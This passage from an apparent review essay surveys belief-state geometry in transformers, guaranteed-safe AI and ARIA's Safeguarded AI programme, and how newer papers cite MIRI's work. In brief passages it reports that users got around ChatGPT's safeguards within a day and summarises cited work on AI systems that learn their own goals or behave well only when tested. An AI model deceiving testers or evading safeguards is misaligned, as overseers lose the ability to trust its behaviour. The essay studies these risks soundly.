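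However, Mess3 has a weakness as a test because its beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. A network that represented only the next-symbol probabilities would produce the same fractal, so the fractal is not the 2024 paper's best evidence, though it is the most striking picture there.

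The better evidence comes from a second process, which generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs from any single layer of the network, but they could from all the layers combined. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-bit probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The network was keeping information that is useful only for predicting bits after the next one.

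The theory implies that this information should be somewhere in the network, but not that a linear map can recover it. Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Linear representation is therefore a finding about networks that learn by gradient descent. Shai and colleagues also had not shown how the network updated its beliefs. In 2024 Shai told Filan that they "very much don't have" a version of the theory that accounted for the limits of a transformer's attention heads. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers, Filan and colleagues, 2025) describes a belief-updating algorithm that works within those limits.

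Training a network for longer doesn't always bring it closer to the Bayesian ideal. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had, and the belief error kept falling. But when he trained one more network ten times longer still, its belief error eventually rose again and began to level off. A finite transformer can't represent the exact beliefs, so it may settle on a nearby approximation. This matters little for the original finding, but it means the theory of optimal prediction doesn't fully determine what a real network learns.

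### From toy processes to language

A process that generated everything on the internet would have far more hidden states than any network has dimensions. If the theory applies to language models, they must compress their beliefs. One way is to track independent parts of the world separately. For example, five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so a joint belief needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need two dimensions each, or ten in total.

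Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues found in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) that transformers keep a separate belief about each part of a process even when they have room for the joint belief. The separate beliefs occupy perpendicular sets of directions in the network. When the process couldn't be divided without losing information, the networks still learned a divided version first and added dimensions later.

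Balcells and colleagues extended the finding to existing language models. Three of the researchers work at Simplex, the organisation that Shai and Riechers founded. The team gave six open-source models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, long sequences of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer each process from the prompt alone, and their predictions usually stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear maps recovered the correct beliefs from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of process and model. R² was very low for shuffled and random beliefs.

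The researchers also edited the part of the activations that carried the belief. Predictions stayed about as accurate as the untouched model's after the targeted edits, but became much worse when the researchers substituted an unrelated belief. This is evidence that the models use the representation. But the researchers had picked processes that the models could predict well. The models' final predictions were also typically no better than those of a simple predictor that looks at the last few letters, and much of the information in the activations never reached the output.

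The evidence from ordinary text is much weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might together encode a belief. He tested whether a position in the triangle formed by each group predicted upcoming words better than any single feature did. Five of 13 groups passed on at least one set of examples, and none of three random groups did. Editing the activations also changed the text as expected in only one of the five, which seemed to concern grammatical person. Levinson, who had a scholarship from Simplex, calls the evidence preliminary. Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary English, so the network's beliefs can't be compared with correct ones.

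*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a hidden variable to the text. Jerpelea steered a language model towards one of eight unrelated features at a time as it wrote, moving between neighbouring features on a ring, and then trained a smaller transformer on the results. A linear map recovered the correct belief about the hidden variable from this transformer with an R² of 0.49. On the same documents, a transformer trained on text in which the variable jumped at random among the eight features reached 0.41. Most of the first transformer's score therefore came from recognising the features, and only a little from having learned how one followed another.

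*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that computational mechanics makes no prediction about how a network will generalise to sequences withheld from training. This is a serious gap for alignment, where the main worry is how a system will behave in situations its developers never tested.

### Simplex

Riechers first encountered the theory around 2005 as an undergraduate at the University of California, Davis, where Crutchfield taught him, and he later earned his doctorate in Crutchfield's group. According to MATS, he then spent five years as a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and more than a decade of experience in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford. He was training rats on simple tasks when ChatGPT came out and made him rethink what intelligence requires. He had come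 across computational mechanics years earlier but had never found a way to apply it.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had persuaded Murfet that singular learning theory could help with alignment, made the same case for computational mechanics. He met Shai at an event for the rationality community, the movement associated with LessWrong, and later wrote to Riechers that the theory was the answer to AI safety. Riechers replied that it wouldn't help, because the theory concerns systems that change over time and he understood transformers to pass information in only one direction. He changed his mind after realising that the relevant change happens as a transformer reads through a text. Gietelink Oldenziel, Shai, Riechers and Sarah Marzen, another specialist in the theory, then began looking for applications together.

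Riechers had been about to take a tenure-track post in Spain, but instead joined MATS in early 2024 to learn more about machine learning. Shai became an affiliate of PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. They founded Simplex that year, naming it after the mathematical term for the triangle of beliefs and its higher-dimensional versions. Astera, a research institute that funds Simplex, describes the group as its largest effort in AI safety.

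None of these four is known to have worked for MIRI or received money from it. The rationality community, which MIRI had helped shape, brought Shai and Gietelink Oldenziel together, but this is too indirect to count as a personnel link. The mathematics came from Crutchfield's group.

### Agents that act

The basic theory specifies what an agent too small to remember everything must remember, which matters for embedded world-models. In other respects, its observer is much like Solomonoff's predictor, since it only watches from outside and updates exactly. Shai told Filan that he would like to know what it means for an agent to contain a model of itself, but that nobody had yet done the work.

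The natural extension uses transducers, hidden processes that also take inputs. An agent's actions can be the inputs and its observations the outputs, so what the agent sees depends on what it does. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) use transducers in *AI in a vat* to study simulated worlds in which people could test AI agents. For any such world, they define a smallest set of predictive states that contains everything an agent could learn about it through a given interface. The most efficient simulations are even more compact, but they rely on "quasi-probabilities", which don't behave like ordinary probabilities, so people can't run these simulations in the usual way, by sampling events, or easily interpret them.

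Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri also worked on dividing a large transducer into smaller ones. With two co-authors, they studied arrangements without feedback in *From monoliths to modules* (2025). In *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), the same three and David Ehrlich consider agents that perceive and respond to one another's actions. They prove that an observer who starts with independent beliefs about the agents can keep tracking each one separately. If five agents each have three hidden states and three possible actions, a joint belief takes 59,048 dimensions, while separate beliefs take 40 in total.

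Transformers trained on simulated agents used roughly the smaller number of dimensions. When the researchers replaced a network's belief about one agent in a two-agent system, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new belief. This intervention worked less well on some other processes. The advantage can also disappear when the observer misses some of what happens. In one experiment, hiding either agent's actions increased the size of the ideal belief from 8 dimensions to about 22.

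Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of data streams can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. The theorem makes the framework very general, but it means such a description is no evidence that two agents exist. The transformer in these experiments predicts what the simulated agents will do without affecting them. It is therefore still outside the process, so the work falls short of the problem that Demski and Garrabrant described.

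The missing case comes up in a LessWrong discussion collected with *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time*. One contributor argues that any agent that performs optimally when rewarded only for prediction must contain the belief-updating structure. This would be a selection theorem of the kind that Altair's group studies. The contributor adds that nobody has worked out the version for agents whose actions change the world, but mentions a brief discussion of it with "Fernando and Vanessa", apparently Rosas and Kosoy. If so, a researcher whom MIRI had funded has discussed extending the theory, but there is no published result from that conversation. The theory of transducers is also described there as the most promising approach to agent foundations, broadly defined.

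Another argument in the discussion connects computational mechanics with natural abstraction. Shai and colleagues started with a known process and looked for its geometry in the network. If researchers could work backwards from the geometry to the process, they might learn which structures in the world a network's concepts correspond to. Crutchfield had also suggested building predictive states on top of one another, which might produce a hierarchy of increasingly compact concepts from raw data.

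Predictive states are also mathematically similar to natural latents. The past and the future are independent given the predictive state, so it meets Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition. The past always determines the predictive state, but the future usually doesn't, so most predictive states fail the redundancy condition and are not natural latents. According to the discussion, constructing predictive states exactly is probably intractable for realistic data, and researchers have hardly developed Crutchfield's hierarchy since he proposed it.

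## Guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for proving that an AI system's risk of causing harm is acceptably low before anyone lets it act. The proposals rely on formal verification, which Soares and Fallenstein left out of MIRI's 2014 agenda because other researchers were already working on it. Several of those researchers later helped write the framework's main paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In it, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues brought a number of existing proposals under one definition and argued that safety-critical AI systems need such a guarantee.

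Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't guarantee that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Even a long run without failures is inconclusive. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human intervening, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of passing the same test. The result may also stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive as they get used to such cars.

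### The three components

A **world model** takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the system will observe. It returns a set instead of a single distribution to allow for uncertainty that nobody can quantify, as infra-Bayesianism does.

A **safety specification** takes a world model and a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and returns a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of an accident.

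A **verifier** takes the same policy and model and computes or estimates that number, usually as a range of possible values. If π is the policy, m the model and V the verifier, the system qualifies as guaranteed safe when

V(π, m) lies inside the range that people have decided to permit

The definition doesn't depend on how developers built the system, which may be a neural network that nobody understands. But the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation.

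"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades possible versions of the world model, the safety specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. The three scales are separate, so a level 5 world model doesn't correspond to a level 5 verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
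| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | People judge safety by intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties | Test templates with random variations |
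| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
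| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people can rely on a program of a few hundred lines to check each step instead of following a long proof themselves. Readers of the Lean proof about FairBot can rely on Lean's kernel in much the same way.

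One system can mix levels. Engineers might describe its sensors with great rigour and the people around it much more loosely.

### A tank that may burst

To see what such a proof establishes, suppose a controller runs a chemical tank that is always in one of three states: normal, hot or burst. In the engineers' world model, a normal tank has at most a 1% chance of becoming hot in any given hour. When the tank is hot, the controller opens a cooling valve. Within the next hour, the tank either returns to normal or bursts, with at most a 0.1% chance of bursting. The specification requires that a tank that starts out normal have at most a 2% chance of bursting within 1,000 hours.

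1. For the tank to burst in a particular hour, it must have become hot in the hour before, and the cooling must then fail. The probability of this is at most 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000.
2. Over 1,000 hours, the probability of a burst is therefore at most 1,000 × 0.00001, or 1%.
3. This is below the permitted 2%, so the verifier accepts the controller.

For a larger system, the verifier can use a certificate, an object that is hard to find but easier to check. Here it could be a score for each state. A burst tank scores 1, a normal tank with k hours left scores k/100,000, and a hot tank scores 0.001 more than a normal one with the same time left. For every probability the model allows, the average score an hour later is no higher than the score now. Since a burst scores 1, its probability can't exceed the starting score of 1,000/100,000, which is again 1%.

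The proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in it. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, it is right throughout n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the model has about a 90.5% chance of being right for all 1,000 hours. The guaranteed limit on the risk of a burst rises from 1% to roughly 10%, and almost all of that comes from possible errors in the model. To keep the limit within 2%, ε must be about 1 in 100,000. The verifier can't establish this figure because it checks only what follows from the model, so somebody has to estimate ε from experience with the real tank.

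Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising a system for a limited time and verifying it again before each renewal. They would also monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup controller if any appear. These precautions help if errors show up before they do damage.

The specification can also leave something out. This one allows a controller to cool the tank by draining hot chemicals into a river. The obvious remedy is a general rule against harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm based on causal models. Roughly, an action causes harm if it leads to a worse outcome than some default and a different action would have led to a better one.

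Whether an action counts as harm then depends on the default outcome it is compared with. Suppose a care robot fails to fetch a patient's medicine, and the patient's outcome scores 0.4 instead of 0.8. The robot has caused harm if the default is the 0.6 that a patient with a robot can normally expect, but not if it is the 0.3 the patient would have had without a robot. A verifier can check for harm against either default, but it can't determine which one to use.

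### Verification and tiling

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent also required proof before it acted, but the Löbian obstacle kept it from approving in advance everything a successor like itself might prove. A verifier usually has the easier task of checking one proof about one controller or one proposed action, which the agent could have done too.

People still have to trust the verifier, but they don't have to prove its soundness in the theory it uses. They can inspect its code and rely on their ordinary confidence in the axioms, as mathematicians do. They also don't need a new verifier for each stronger AI system. The Löbian obstacle therefore doesn't arise as long as people choose the verifier and keep control of it. It could arise if an AI system had to decide, without human help, whether to adopt a new verifier as strong as the old one.

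Tiling was also supposed to work for a successor too intelligent to predict. A verifier can check each action after the system proposes it, so it doesn't need to predict the proposal, but it does need to predict the action's effects. Similarly, an inspector can check a bridge she could never have designed, but only if she has a correct theory of loads. As the proposals become stranger, the world model has to cover more.

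I think the framework avoids the Löbian obstacle and leaves most of the difficulty in the model and the specification. That difficulty predates the framework. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent also had to prove that its actions would lead to its goal, and they assumed it could describe both the goal and the world in its theory. In 2014, MIRI treated describing the world and describing the goal as separate problems, under the headings of realistic world-models and value learning. At level 4 of the specification scale, neural networks have to connect words such as "harm" to physical states, which is a version of the diamond problem.

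Dalrymple and colleagues don't discuss Löb's theorem or tiling, so they don't make either half of this argument in those terms. One of them, Ammann (2026), has since argued for something close to the second half. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme based on the framework, she writes that as automated proof improves, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that help people examine those assumptions, for example by looking for edge cases and counterexamples.

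### The seventeen authors

Most of the researchers who wrote the paper came from established academic fields. Sanjit Seshia, Alessandro Abate, Clark Barrett and Jeannette Wing had worked on formal verification. Christian Szegedy, who was at xAI when the paper came out, had proposed training AI systems to turn the mathematical literature into formal proofs. Joshua Tenenbaum and Tan Zhi-Xuan work on probabilistic programming, in which a program describes an uncertain process and a computer infers what probably happened. Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, Ding Zhao applies machine learning to robots, and Joseph Halpern is known for his formal theories of causation and uncertainty.

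Stuart Russell had already called for AI systems that would be provably beneficial to people, and Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had published a proposal for provably safe systems in 2023. Ben Goldhaber and Nora Ammann coordinated the project. Ammann had also posted the first announcement of ILIAD, so she knew the newer theory programmes well.

Joar Skalse, one of the two lead authors, has the clearest tie to MIRI because he co-authored a 2019 paper with Hubinger, Garrabrant and others on training that accidentally produces systems with their own goals. This doesn't establish that MIRI ever employed or funded him, and much of his other research concerns reward functions. Omohundro, Russell and the other authors may also have such ties, since their possible advisory roles at MIRI have not been checked.

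Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark realised how similar their plans were when they attended the 2023 government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. They call this a key cause of the paper. Dalrymple also credits Eric Drexler's "open agency model" of February 2023, which had already separated specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the basic design back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. The paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI does not depend on any MIRI theorem.

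### Dalrymple and Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", is a software engineer who joined the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British funding body that has also supported Kosoy and Appel. Before that, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, he co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, worked at Twitter, and spent five years developing a plan for using mathematics to make AI reliable. ARIA's short biography of him mentions no work at MIRI.

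Dalrymple published the plan for his £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, early in 2024. He wanted to build mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in areas such as power grids. Successful demonstrations might persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs. Bengio joined as scientific director. The German technology magazine t3n pointed out in *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* that gatekeepers were still hypothetical and formal verification worked only for fairly small systems.

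ARIA funded nine teams to work on applications, two of them led from Oxford. One of the Oxford teams, described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), is studying how multi-agent reinforcement learning could coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid. Small changes in when these devices run could free up as much energy as several large power plants. But grid operators haven't adopted the method because it comes without safety guarantees.

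In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the main machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have most of the skills he had planned to fund, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the mathematical tools.

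The same progress undermined the case for gatekeepers. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI while developers still kept the most dangerous models off the open market. ARIA says the pace of progress disproved the assumption that developers might hold those models back. It dropped a planned second round of grants for power grids and other physical systems, but let the first-round projects finish. By May 2026 Ammann had become programme director and Dalrymple a technical adviser. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and wants the programme to make society more resilient instead.

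The first applications under the new plan are in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of real software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. An earlier American military research programme is a good precedent. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, even when installed in a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

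In October 2026, ARIA was still accepting proposals, with a deadline at the end of the month. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

This is a considerable retreat from the 2024 plan. The guarantee now mostly covers things that AI systems produce, such as code, and covers little of what the systems themselves might do. This makes the world model far easier to build, because a program's behaviour depends on much less of the world than a general-purpose agent's does. Ammann still expects to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She also acknowledges that how much AI agents can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

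### Can anyone build the models?

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to their framework, which is that the world may be too complex or chaotic for anyone to model accurately enough, even in principle. They doubt, for example, that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself be a human-level AI system.

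Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to guarantee that an AI is safe. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law. Attackers have also broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were presumably sound, but they didn't cover everything the attackers could do.

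The first of Dalrymple and colleagues' three answers is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. To account for people, the model can allow a set of possible behaviours, and the system must be safe for all of them. This is correct, but it can make the guarantee useless. For example, if the model of a road allows pedestrians to do anything, a car may have to stay parked to be certain of never hitting one.

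Their second answer is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans to take control must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. I find this less convincing, because the system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan it might adopt. The system's knowledge may also be buried in a neural network, where nobody can audit it.

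The third is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best answer, because outsiders can dispute an assumption only if they know about it. But it defends the method without justifying the word "guaranteed", since a critic can agree that other methods have the same weakness and conclude that no one can offer a guarantee for a system that acts freely in the world.

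Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model may be easier to understand than the system it is used to check. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. The comparison works for chess because people invented the rules and wrote them down, but in medicine or economics most of the effort goes into finding the rules.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI see value in simple cases as well as hard ones. Simple cases include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens and a computer chip that provably works only in one place. At the other extreme, they imagine an AI system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate and proves that these won't damage ecosystems. The main difference is that the climate case requires somebody to describe much more of the world correctly.

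Recent work on software shows that one of the three components, the verifier, is improving quickly. According to Inc. Russia, an AI tool verified a protocol used by the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had previously taken three specialists five months. Barrett has co-founded a company, &Truth, to verify software in this way. But Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first specify how a program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

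Some specialists have found the same limits in practice. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults by testing the verified code. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may feel safer than they are. These criticisms concern software verification in general, but they apply more strongly to a framework that must also model the world outside the computer.

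Time is another difficulty. While he was still programme director, Dalrymple told *The Guardian* that people can't assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science needed to ensure it was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* also carried these remarks. Dalrymple said the next best thing was to control and limit the damage. He evidently doesn't expect adequate world models to arrive before the systems they are meant to check, though he didn't say such models are impossible.

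## How often newer papers cite the older work

The three works that best represent MIRI's agent foundations research are *Logical Induction*, *Embedded Agency*, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper. The main papers on natural latents and guaranteed-safe AI cite none of them, and neither does a 2025 position paper on singular learning theory (SLT). Two of these newer papers cite other work by MIRI's researchers, usually for a problem it describes and never for a theorem. Papers by Kosoy, whom MIRI funded, do cite *Logical Induction* and *Embedded Agency*, as do a survey for mathematicians and a 2026 proposal for an AI system that only makes predictions.

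### The count

The count covers seven papers from 2024 to 2026. It includes every reference in three of them: Wentworth and Lorell's paper on natural latents, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' position paper on SLT, and Dalrymple and colleagues' paper on guaranteed-safe AI. It includes only particular citations from the other four: Levine's survey of mathematical problems in AI safety; Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026); and two infra-Bayesian papers, one by Appel and Kosoy and one by Kosoy and Pathak. For these four, "not checked" means that the paper may or may not cite the work.

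A cited work counts as MIRI-linked if its authors include Yudkowsky or any of the eleven researchers in the earlier table of careers.

| Newer paper | *Logical Induction* | *Embedded Agency* | Tiling paper | Other MIRI-linked works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents, 2025 | No | No | No | 0 of 5 references |
| SLT position paper, 2025 | No | No | No | 7 of about 120 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, 2024 | No | No | No | 5 of more than 200 |
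| Survey for mathematicians, 2026 | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | At least 4 |
| Honest predictor, 2026 | Not checked | Yes | Not checked | Not checked |
| Infra-Bayesianism, 2025 | Yes, in a shorter version | No | Not checked | At least 1 |
| Infra-Bayesianism, 2026 | Not checked | Yes | Not checked | At least 2 |

The three complete reference lists contain none of the nine possible citations of the target works. Of their roughly 340 references, 12 (about 3.5%) are to other MIRI-linked works.

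Three reference lists are too few to show that papers in the newer programmes rarely cite the target works. Even if half of all such papers cited at least one of them, there would be a 12.5% chance that three papers picked at random cited none. If 63% did, the chance would be about 5%.

The seven papers are not a random sample either. Each is prominent in its programme or has a known connection to MIRI's work, and some of their citations were already known when the count began. The papers marked "yes" are especially unsuitable for estimating a rate, because a known citation is a reason for including them. The sample has no paper on computational mechanics, so the count can't show how often papers in that programme cite the older work. A fairer test would choose, say, ten papers from each programme before anyone looked at their references.

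The MIRI-linked total also depends heavily on whose work is counted. Stuart Armstrong co-wrote one of the MIRI papers that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, but he is not among the twelve people whose work counts. They also cite six of his other works, so adding him would raise their total from 5 to 11. Also adding Paul Christiano, a co-author of the FairBot theorem, would raise it to 13. One of Christiano's two papers, on training language models to follow instructions, is not a continuation of agent foundations.

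### What the twelve citations are for

Of the twelve MIRI-linked citations in the complete lists, one is for a definition, seven are for problems and four are background.

| Cited work | Year | Newer paper | What it is cited for | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | 2015 | Guaranteed-safe AI | What it means for a system to accept correction | Definition |
| *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* | 2019 | Guaranteed-safe AI | A measure of safety can fail once a system optimises for it | Problem |
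| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 2019 | Guaranteed-safe AI | A system may learn the wrong goal, or behave well only in tests | Problem |
| *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* | 2021 | Guaranteed-safe AI | Models that allow a range of possible behaviours | Background |
| *Creating Friendly AI* | 2001 | Guaranteed-safe AI | An early warning about advanced AI | Background |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 2019 | SLT | Training may favour simple, misaligned solutions | Problem |
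| *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* | 2019 | SLT | The same | Problem |
| *Sleeper Agents* | 2024 | SLT | The same training data can fit several kinds of behaviour | Problem |
| *Deep Deceptiveness* | 2023 | SLT | Capabilities may generalise further than alignment | Problem |
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* | 2007 | SLT | Human values involve many rules and exceptions | Problem |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 2018 | SLT | Generalisation matters throughout AI safety | Background |
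| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | 2004 | SLT | The history of concern about alignment | Background |

Only *Corrigibility* clearly belongs to agent foundations in the narrow sense. It is by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky and covers a topic in MIRI's 2014 agenda. *Sleeper Agents*, the furthest from agent foundations, is an experimental paper on language models that counts as MIRI-linked only because its first author, Hubinger, used to work at MIRI.

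Dalrymple and colleagues use the 2015 paper's definition of corrigibility when they describe cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person and an AI system as players in a game. Both players have the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. If a robot is cutting a hedge and its owner tells it to stop, the order is evidence that more cutting would lower the reward, so the robot has a reason to obey. The hope is that this will make the system corrigible.

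This is a weak result link. The game comes from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two other researchers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it as one of several ways to create a safety specification, and the definition of guaranteed-safe AI would be the same without it.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's paper is about Goodhart's law, which people often state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, if a safety specification measures harm by the number of injuries that clinics report, an AI system could satisfy it by making clinics harder to reach. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to withstand a system that is good at planning. They cite Manheim and Garrabrant's paper alongside four other formal studies, but don't use any specific part of its classification. Both papers address the same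 problem, but Dalrymple and colleagues could have learned of it from any of the five studies or from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper.

The background citations affect the argument even less. Yudkowsky's 2001 work appears in a list of eleven early warnings that begins with Samuel Butler's in 1863. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* is one of four mathematical sources cited for modelling human behaviour as a range of possibilities. Joseph Halpern, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, co-wrote another of the four in 2013, eight years before Kosoy and Appel's work.

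Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make more use of Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. They cite it for the premise of their argument about shortcuts, that human values are complex. They thus connect an informal worry from one of MIRI's founders to a mathematical theory of learning. However, Yudkowsky wrote about the worry six years before the tiling paper, and it doesn't depend on any of the mathematics MIRI produced later.

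### The paper that both programmes cite

*Risks from Learned Optimization* is the only MIRI-linked work that both the SLT and guaranteed-safe AI papers cite. The paper, by Hubinger, Garrabrant, Joar Skalse and two others, is about how training could produce a system with its own goal. Such a system might recognise when people are testing it and behave well only during those tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues give this possibility as one reason not to rely on tests alone. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the paper more briefly, as one of five works on how a preference for simple solutions could lead to misalignment.

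Skalse also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, so its citation is partly a self-citation. It is therefore weaker evidence of MIRI's wider influence than a citation from someone with no such connection.

Garrabrant co-wrote both *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Embedded Agency*, which overlap on this problem. A researcher who learns of the problem from *Risks from Learned Optimization* has little reason to also cite *Embedded Agency*. Counting only citations of the target works could therefore miss some of their indirect influence on newer papers.

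### Levine's survey

Levine uses MIRI's theorems more than the three papers with complete lists do. His section on cooperation depends on the FairBot theorem and on Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, and both are clear result links. He explains logical induction's no-exploitation condition but derives nothing from it, and he calls the theory "one answer" to how to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

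The survey also covers natural latents, condensation and SLT, so a mathematician who reads it will find both MIRI's work and the newer theories. But Levine arranges the survey by field of mathematics. He puts FairBot and logical induction under logic and game theory, natural latents and condensation under probability and causality, and SLT under analysis and geometry. He doesn't present any of the newer theories as a development of logical induction.

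Levine builds his discussion of what an agent is from sources other than MIRI, though MIRI's ideas would fit naturally there. One source is the economic theory of an agent that maximises expected utility, which he considers unrealistic because exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation. His alternative, from theoretical neuroscience, is an agent that considers only a simple family of beliefs and chooses the one closest to the exact Bayesian answer.

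In this theory, a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe, and the agent tries to avoid observations that are surprising under that distribution. The surprise of an observation with probability p is −log p. Suppose an agent's goal distribution assigns 90% to feeling warm and 10% to feeling cold. The surprise is then about 0.11 for warmth and 2.30 for cold. If the agent has a 50% chance of being cold without a coat, its expected surprise is about 1.20. If a coat reduces that chance to 10%, the expected surprise falls to about 0.33, so the agent puts on the coat. The agent also values observations that it expects to learn something from.

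Like Levine, Demski and Garrabrant were concerned that a real agent is too small to reason perfectly about its world. But Levine's agent still has fixed channels for observation and action, like Alexei, the video game player in Demski and Garrabrant's example. The agent updates its beliefs about the state of the world but not its model of how the world works. Levine's account therefore covers the limits on an agent's computation but leaves out most of what Demski and Garrabrant meant by embedding.

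Levine introduces natural latents after discussing a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that cope well with changes to their environment. Under certain conditions, an observer who knows what such an agent wants can work out its causal model of the world from its choices. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works better.

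Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients who have the condition and 20% of those who don't, while treatment B cures 40% and 60%. An observer gradually raises the probability that a patient has the condition. The best agent switches from B to A when the probability passes 4/9, because the two treatments are then equally good:

0.9 × 4/9 + 0.2 × 5/9 = 0.4 × 4/9 + 0.6 × 5/9

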